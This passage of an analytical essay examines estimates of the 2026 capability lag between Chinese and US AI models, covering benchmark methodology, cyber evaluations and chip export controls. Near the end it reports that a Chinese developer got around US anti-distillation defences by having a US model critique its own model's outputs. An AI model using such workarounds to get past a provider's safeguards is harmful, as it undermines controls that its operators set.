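Epoch AI also reports the 2026 gap as 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Its estimates of how fast the frontier has risen since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year. Dividing the gap by the pace gives

$$\frac{8}{15} \times 12 = 6.4 \text{ months} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{8}{14} \times 12 = 6.9 \text{ months}$$

Both results are well above the four months that Epoch AI reports. Most of the difference comes from its rule for a match:

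1. Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and re-estimates every model's score from each sample.
2. It compares the open model with each closed model that led the field in the past.
3. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.
4. The lag is the time since the leading closed model last met this condition.

An open model therefore counts as matching a closed model unless the closed model is significantly better, so it can "match" one that beats it in 94% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months, close to the result of the division.

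At 14 to 15 points a year, four months of progress is about 5 points, so the rule in effect leaves out about 3 of the 8 points. The US-China series leaves out only one point, or less than a month of progress, which is one reason it gives a longer lag than the open-weight series.

The significance rule shortens the measured lag for models with few test results, because their scores are uncertain and it is harder to show that an older closed model is better. The four-month figure is therefore best read as the shortest average lag that fits the data well, and six months is a better central estimate.

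### CAISI's item response model

CAISI also combines many tests into one score using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

If model *i* has ability $\theta_i$ and task *j* has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model solves the task with probability

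$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model, because it treats tasks as differing only in difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

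The scores are easiest to understand as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula makes the odds equal to $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds. For models with scores $S_a$ and $S_b$,

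$$\text{ratio of odds} = 10^{(S_a - S_b)/400}$$

In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4-Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. The same ratio makes a large difference to success rates on hard tasks and hardly any on easy ones.

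| Chance that V4-Pro solves the task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

These are chances on a single task, and average scores on a whole test differ much less. Suppose V4-Pro solves 99% of the easiest third of the tasks, 50% of the middle third and 1% of the hardest third, for an average of 50%. If GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high in each third, its average is only about 69%. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 led V4-Pro by at most 39 percentage points.

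CAISI converts scores into months by plotting them against release dates and looking for the US model at the same level. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap in points is a worse measure of the time lag, because it jumps whenever a US company releases a better model. V4-Pro was only 199 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, about a threefold difference in odds. GPT-5.5's release in April more than doubled the gap, but it did not change when US models had reached V4-Pro's level.

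Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question whether methods for human examinations suit this kind of data. An examination has many students and relatively few questions, whereas an AI comparison has few models (CAISI's had 35) and far more questions. The models' abilities may also cluster instead of spreading out evenly. The concern may extend to the ECI, which uses a statistical model to put about 40 benchmarks on one scale. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the ECI's creators describe that model as similar in spirit to item response theory.

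A single ability score also cannot show that a model is strong in one subject and weak in another. CAISI partly avoids this problem by scoring GLM-5.2 separately on cyber.

### Public and held-out tests

A held-out benchmark is a test whose questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them. CAISI used two in its evaluation of V4-Pro. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen. The table combines results from CAISI's two studies.

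| Test | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% | Not tested |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
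| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% | 98% |

V4-Pro equalled or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the public tests, but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. This helps explain why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's published results made V4-Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

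*DeepSeek-V4* limits its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag to standard reasoning tests, on which V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests on agent tasks, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes the estimate as though it covered the whole model.

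Chinese models may do worse on held-out tests because their developers have tuned them to the public ones. Epoch AI considers this plausible for open-weight models in general, and lists it as a reason its average may understate the gap. This can happen without cheating. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a well-known test, the model will improve more on those tasks than on others.

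CAISI's results do not prove that this happened. V4-Pro also did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. In addition, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are hard for every model, which leaves more room for scores to differ.

The two software tests offer a closer comparison, but whether the gap is wider on the held-out test depends on which model GLM-5.2 is compared with. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-bench Verified and about five times on the held-out PortBench. The odds for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. These ratios are rough, because a PortBench score is the share of checks that the rewritten program passes. The tests also require different work, since SWE-bench Verified involves repairing faults in existing software and PortBench involves rewriting a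 whole tool. Tuning to public tests probably accounts for some of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

Z.ai made a bolder claim than DeepSeek, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

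### Saturated tests

All of CAISI's mathematics tests were saturated, meaning the best models did so well that their scores no longer showed which was better. OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between GPT-5.5's 100% and V4-Pro's 97% is one problem.

On such tests, a follower seems to have caught up even if the leader can solve much harder problems, because the tests don't include those problems. Developers who compare models mainly on saturated tests will therefore report a lag close to zero. In CAISI's statistical model, tasks that nearly every model solves also provide little information about which model is better. Mathematics was still one of the five subject areas that CAISI weighted equally in May.

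Faulty questions cause a similar problem. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%. If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and score differences above that level may reflect which model reproduces the errors.

### The choice of subject

A model can be close to the frontier in one subject and far behind in another. CAISI did not calculate a lag when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but the model's scores show how much an estimate could vary by subject.

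| Test | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 50.5% |
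| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% |

K2 Thinking narrowly beat the three-month-old GPT-5 on one mathematics test but scored well below it on the other. In software and hacking it had not reached the level of Opus 4, so its lag there was more than five months. Any average lag depends on how much weight each subject gets. These results are consistent with Chinese developers catching up faster on exam questions than on tasks that take many steps.

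Seven months later, however, GLM-5.2 was relatively strong at hacking. CAISI matched it to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months, and to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six. The cyber score included ExploitBench, in which a model gets a version of the engine that runs programs in the Chrome browser, along with a patch for a known flaw, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

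### The British cyber tests

AISI used two kinds of hacking test. The larger set has 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person without cyber expertise, and eight would need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

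The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with no defenders trying to stop it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

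V4-Pro did worse on the network than AISI's headline range suggests. It performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best US model even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The lag narrowed even though US models improved quickly at hacking up to February 2026. But GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched US models from before the particularly large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warns that its result does not predict how long open models will take to reproduce those jumps.

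CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 on different hacking tasks, and both matched it to the same US model, Opus 4.6. This agreement makes the four-month lag in narrow cyber skills one of the better supported estimates.

### Budgets and test settings

An agent may solve more tasks if it can work for longer, so testers have to set a limit. CAISI counts *weighted tokens*:

$$W = \text{output} + 0.23 \times \text{unique input} + 0.02 \times \text{total input}$$

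The total input is usually much larger than the unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, with a unique input of one million and a total input of ten million, uses 630,000 weighted tokens. This would exceed CAISI's limit for SWE-bench Verified (500,000) but not for PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond (one million). CAISI says it usually gets lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other testers do, probably because of differences in budgets, instructions and agent software.

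Every model had the same token limit, but a tight limit could still lower the score of a model that needs many attempts to find a solution. AISI checked this for its narrow tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and using a larger set of 96 tasks. Each Chinese model still matched the same US models.

The same number of tokens costs much less with some models than with others. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 71 runs with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's lag might therefore be shorter in a comparison at equal cost, if some of the extra runs got further than the average one.

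Small choices in test setup can also change scores by more than the models differ. For the mathematics tests in its July study, CAISI used an answer format recommended by Z.ai. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, a larger gap than the one between most of the leading models' scores on those tests.

CAISI also switched off some of the US models' safeguards for its July capability tests, to keep refusals from lowering their scores. The results may therefore show more capability than an ordinary customer can get from the US models. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not look for their best settings.

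### Why 2.7% is not a time

Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". Its evidence was Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese score.

This percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero point of an Arena score is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the same 39 points would be 8.4%, but visitors' preferences would not change. Arena's scale resembles the one used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 39-point lead therefore means visitors prefer the US model about 56% of the time.

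The best US score in the AI Index rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in 13 months. Over the same period, the gap between the US and China grew from 5 points to 39. At the US pace, 39 points take roughly five months, which is within the range of the other estimates. The AI Index therefore does not show that China had caught up.

Arena has other weaknesses as a measure of capability. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that companies could gain an advantage by testing different versions of a model before listing one publicly, and that training on additional Arena data raised scores on tests derived from Arena. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well a developer has adapted to the website.

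### Criticism of CAISI

The Decoder suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on chips. A finding that Chinese models are well behind could make those controls look effective.

CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4-Pro did well. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, which makes a technical mistake less likely.

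An advance commitment does not make the selection neutral, however, because someone still had to decide which subjects to include and how much each should count. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, one of the tests with the largest gaps, because it is useful only if its questions stay secret.

CAISI also changed its set of tests between the two studies. The July comparison left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored similarly on the eight tests they shared. GLM-5.2 was ahead on six of them, but its lead was more than about two points only on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI matched V4-Pro to GPT-5 from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 from December. The fall in the lag from eight months to six may therefore partly reflect the choice of tests, as well as progress in China.

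CAISI's results do not look like an effort to belittle Chinese models. It reported a lag of only four months on cyber tasks, a sensitive subject for the US government, and AISI's separate tests support that figure. CAISI also found that V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Its estimate of an eight-month lag for V4-Pro is close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months. The estimate is credible for the mix of tasks CAISI chose, though a different reasonable mix could easily have moved it by a couple of months.

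### Whether the gap was widening

CAISI's chart in May showed US models pulling away from Chinese ones, and CFR also thought the US lead might be growing. The Decoder contrasted CAISI's chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

Part of this dispute is about units, because the gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. The estimates in months showed no consistent trend up to mid-July. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose from 3 months to 4, CAISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 6 between V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and AISI's range fell from 6-10 months to 4-7. Using a different matching rule or set of tests can change an estimate by about as much. By then Moonshot had announced a larger model, Kimi K3, which AISI planned to test once the weights were public.

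## July to December 2026: Kimi K3, newer US models and the shortage of chips

In July 2026 a new Moonshot model, Kimi K3, made it look as though China had almost caught up. By late November, newer US models had moved well ahead of the best Chinese ones. People close to Z.ai and Moonshot expected the companies' next large models to be late, because US measures had made it harder to rent chips and to distil US models.

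### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, which scaling01 compared with those of three recent US models.

| US model | Time on the market before K3 | Benchmarks on which K3 scored higher |
|---|---|---|
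| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 days | 30 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 days | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 days | 19 of 35 |

K3 also did well on some outside tests. Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came first on WebDev Arena, where models design web pages, and tied with Fable 5 for first on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes fast programs for GPUs. Faster programs let a laboratory run more experiments on the same hardware, which is especially useful when it has few chips.

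Moonshot's choice of benchmarks suited its model, however. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35, and none covered hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar slant, because agent tasks and short coding problems account for 58% of its weight.

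K3's capability lag depended heavily on the measure. scaling01 put it at about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but on FrontierMath alone it was more than seven months. Using results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2). This fell between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The ECI covers the broadest mix of subjects of the three measures. Its estimate is close to Kimi K2.6's five-month lag in April, so by this measure Moonshot had kept up with US progress but had hardly narrowed the gap.

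By extending the trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's ECI score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forecast assumes that Chinese developers keep up their earlier pace, and it predates the US restrictions on their access to rented chips.

### The joint cyber test

The British and American testing institutes examined K3 together within a week of its announcement. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the average ExploitBench score of the leading US models.

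| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate stages, such as making the browser engine crash or gaining access to its memory. All of K3's score came from these stages. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, which is usually an attacker's goal.

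K3 did better on the simulated network than its average suggests, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best US models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

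The institutes described the assessment as preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison shows the most those models can do. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, so other companies can run the model on their own servers.

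The assessment does not express these differences in months. CAISI and AISI had each found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. K3 beat GLM-5.2, so K3's lag on such tasks was probably no more than about five months. The difference in scores was still very large because US models had improved sharply in April.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. Anthropic blocks most requests for advanced hacking help, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little such help. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best outputs. Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

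The hacking results are weak evidence for the accusation. A company that trained its model mainly for coding and office tasks would get the same pattern whether or not it used distillation. Anthropic has also accused Z.ai of distilling Claude, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3's announcement, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only near the end of K3's training.

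### Almost level in July, falling behind by November

scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, while the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. Both companies released these models in the first days of September, seven weeks after K3's announcement.

These releases immediately widened the gap in points, while the time lag kept growing by just one day each day. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was about 1.5 months behind in mid-July and would have been three months behind by early September if no other Chinese model had improved on it. An observer could therefore fairly call the gap unusually small in July and widening in September, even though the quality of Chinese research had not changed.

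Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved model, in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the highest score of any Chinese model. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Artificial Analysis had by then changed its tests, adding one that measures how often a model makes things up. Chinese models did slightly worse on that test, so part of the 18-point gap may come from the new tests.

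Estimates in months changed much less. Tom's Hardware cites two of the estimates in the table. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, reports another from the technology news site The Information.

| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
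| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | September | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | Autumn | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek's internal estimate, relayed by SBS | November | Chinese models and the best US ones | 3 to 6 months |

Except for the first, these estimates cover roughly the same range as those from the spring. Tom's Hardware mentions Epoch AI's figure just after describing Chinese models as weak in cybersecurity, so the figure may reflect hacking ability more than general ability.

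Tom's Hardware also warns that the gap could reach nine months. SBS reports that a forecast from inside DeepSeek gave the same number, but only if US companies blocked distillation completely. By the end of November, the evidence that China was falling further behind consisted mostly of differences in scores and predictions about models that did not yet exist.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

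Chinese laboratories had picked up reasoning training within months and agent training within half a year, and they had developed methods of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argued in April that this was probably not enough for them to catch up, because the leading US companies had around ten times as much compute. A company with less compute can try to use it more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the output of their models. But each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one, since a tenfold difference stays the same if both become twice as efficient.

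Inventing better methods is the only one of the three that could put a follower ahead. A shortage of chips gives a laboratory a strong reason to look for savings, and DeepSeek found some with latent attention and GRPO. A smaller laboratory can also take more risks with unusual designs, because it loses less money if a training run fails. The leaders' runs cost more, so they may prefer methods they know.

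But testing new methods takes compute, and AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs. With more compute, the leaders can test more ideas, and at larger scales. They can also pay staff more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the US salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster, if anything.

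Copying saves a follower some research but not most of it, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. US companies can also copy from the Chinese reports, and they recruit researchers from universities and smaller laboratories.

Copying also takes time, because even a Chinese company that understands a new US method immediately has to train a model with it. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months. The US frontier gains about 3.6 ECI points in that time, at the recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year, so the Chinese company's finished model would have been competitive three months earlier.

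In practice, a company may not be ready to start training on the day it learns of the method. If it starts a new run every *T* months, each run takes *m* months and US methods appear at random times, the average time from learning a method to finishing a model that uses it is

$$\frac{T}{2} + m$$

Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart. With *T* = 6 and *m* = 3, the average delay is six months, and it would rise to nine if the interval doubled to a year. These figures apply to one company and to methods that need a new pretraining run. Reasoning training did not need one. The first Chinese model to use a method would usually appear sooner, because several companies start runs at different times.

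Training on the leaders' outputs, known as distillation, helps followers much more than it helps leaders, so Epoch AI considers it the most promising of the three approaches. It estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The leaders can prevent followers from distilling their strongest models by withholding them or selling them only to selected customers.

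Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, but describes this as an opinion based on limited evidence. Another advance as large as reasoning models could change the result if a smaller company found it first. Epoch AI also notes that some Chinese companies may prefer to offer the best model at a low price, which requires less compute than leading the field.

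K3's results are consistent with Moonshot partly making up for a shortage of compute. In the earlier example, in which effective compute grew tenfold each year, a tenfold disadvantage produced a lag of 12 months. A lag of 5.3 months would correspond to a disadvantage of about 2.8-fold. If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute, it would have made up a factor of about 3.6 through better methods, distillation or both. That factor depends on the assumed growth rate, which nobody has measured well.

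### Whether the compute gap is growing

The tenfold figure is a rough description of companies' total compute. The strongest evidence for it is that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The figure may not fit Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much larger than those two Chinese start-ups.

Epoch AI's estimates for R1 and o1 also differ by a factor of about ten. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between US and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. Training compute is also an imperfect measure, because the model with the most compute isn't always the best. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was too.

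Epoch AI guessed in April that the overall gap in compute had changed little, but it saw reasons to expect the gap to grow. US companies were building data centres that would each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of GPUs, while China made fewer and weaker chips. The leaders could also use their better models to speed up their research, which Epoch AI considered a small advantage at the time but one likely to increase. It thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, and was less sure about later years.

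The essay quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the truth "may be" that "the gap is actually widening". He knows what one of the leading Chinese companies can do, but he made the remark months before K3 appeared, and the essay does not say how he measured the gap.

Epoch AI mentioned that Chinese companies could get more compute despite export controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In November the US government restricted these rentals.

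### The November rule on rented chips

US export controls had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this on a large scale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the main provisions, which took effect three days later:

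- Anyone supplying controlled chips to a data centre needs a US licence if the centre gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. This applies worldwide, and linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the seller files monthly reports.
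- Chip factories face tighter limits on making advanced chips for Chinese designers.

Renting computing power purely for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, can remain exempt.

The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is low for pretraining but leaves some room for post-training. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s, for R1's main reinforcement learning runs, so a company could still rent enough chips to repeat them. Training DeepSeek-V3, which has a quarter as many parameters as K3, took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would take about five months on 750 chips.

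The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that computing power rented abroad accounts for 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of this rented computing power is in South-East Asia. Losing the whole 23% would multiply China's disadvantage in computing power by 1.3. In the example with tenfold yearly growth, that would add about 1.4 months to the lag.

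The true effect on leading models could be larger, because companies rent the newest chips for their most demanding work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). His claim does not establish whether each company rented or smuggled the chips.

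Suppliers and lenders reacted before the 90 days ended. Nvidia told server manufacturers to stop deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. A data-centre executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) described the suspension as temporary.

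The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, which uses figures from Bloomberg, reports that several bankers paused loans tied to Chinese customers or decided against them. Some lenders had already begun asking for high termination fees in case a Chinese tenant had to leave. Bloomberg also found spare computing capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the chips Chinese companies wanted were therefore available, but legal or commercial barriers kept the companies from using them.

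### Delays at Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek

In late November, Reuters described the first effects on Chinese developers in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better US defences against distillation and thought the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

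The rule cannot have caused the original delay, because it took effect within days of Z.ai's planned release date. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and an increase that large can cause training problems on its own.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. In that case, Kimi K4 might appear around mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

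A longer interval between releases would also raise Moonshot's average capability lag, which, with regular releases, equals the lag on release day plus half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would add three months to the average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as K3 did.

Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe. The new control applies there too, so the search will help only if Moonshot's provider obtains a licence or the amount of computing power stays below the threshold. The government has promised to consider licence applications case by case but has not yet shown how strict it will be.

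A second person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot had also turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. The defences had not cut it off from OpenAI entirely, though. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays an October report from The Information that Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 both relied heavily on Astra's outputs.

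By November, it had become almost impossible for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers to extract the full reasoning of the best US models, employees told The Information, according to SBS. Some US models seemed to give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. One Chinese company responded by having a US model criticise and correct answers from the company's own model, which does not require access to the US model's reasoning. A researcher at a major Chinese technology company said "we are finished" and that many colleagues wanted to leave AI training.

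Nearly all of these accounts come from unnamed people, and the longest delays they describe are for scenarios in which Chinese companies lose all access to overseas chips or US models. Neither had happened by the end of November. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Moonshot declined to comment to The Information on the cancelled deal.

### What Chinese chips can replace

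Some Chinese companies answered the restrictions by promising to use more domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that domestic chips would support all of the company's training. The next day MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told staff that the company would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips more quickly, an employee told The Information.

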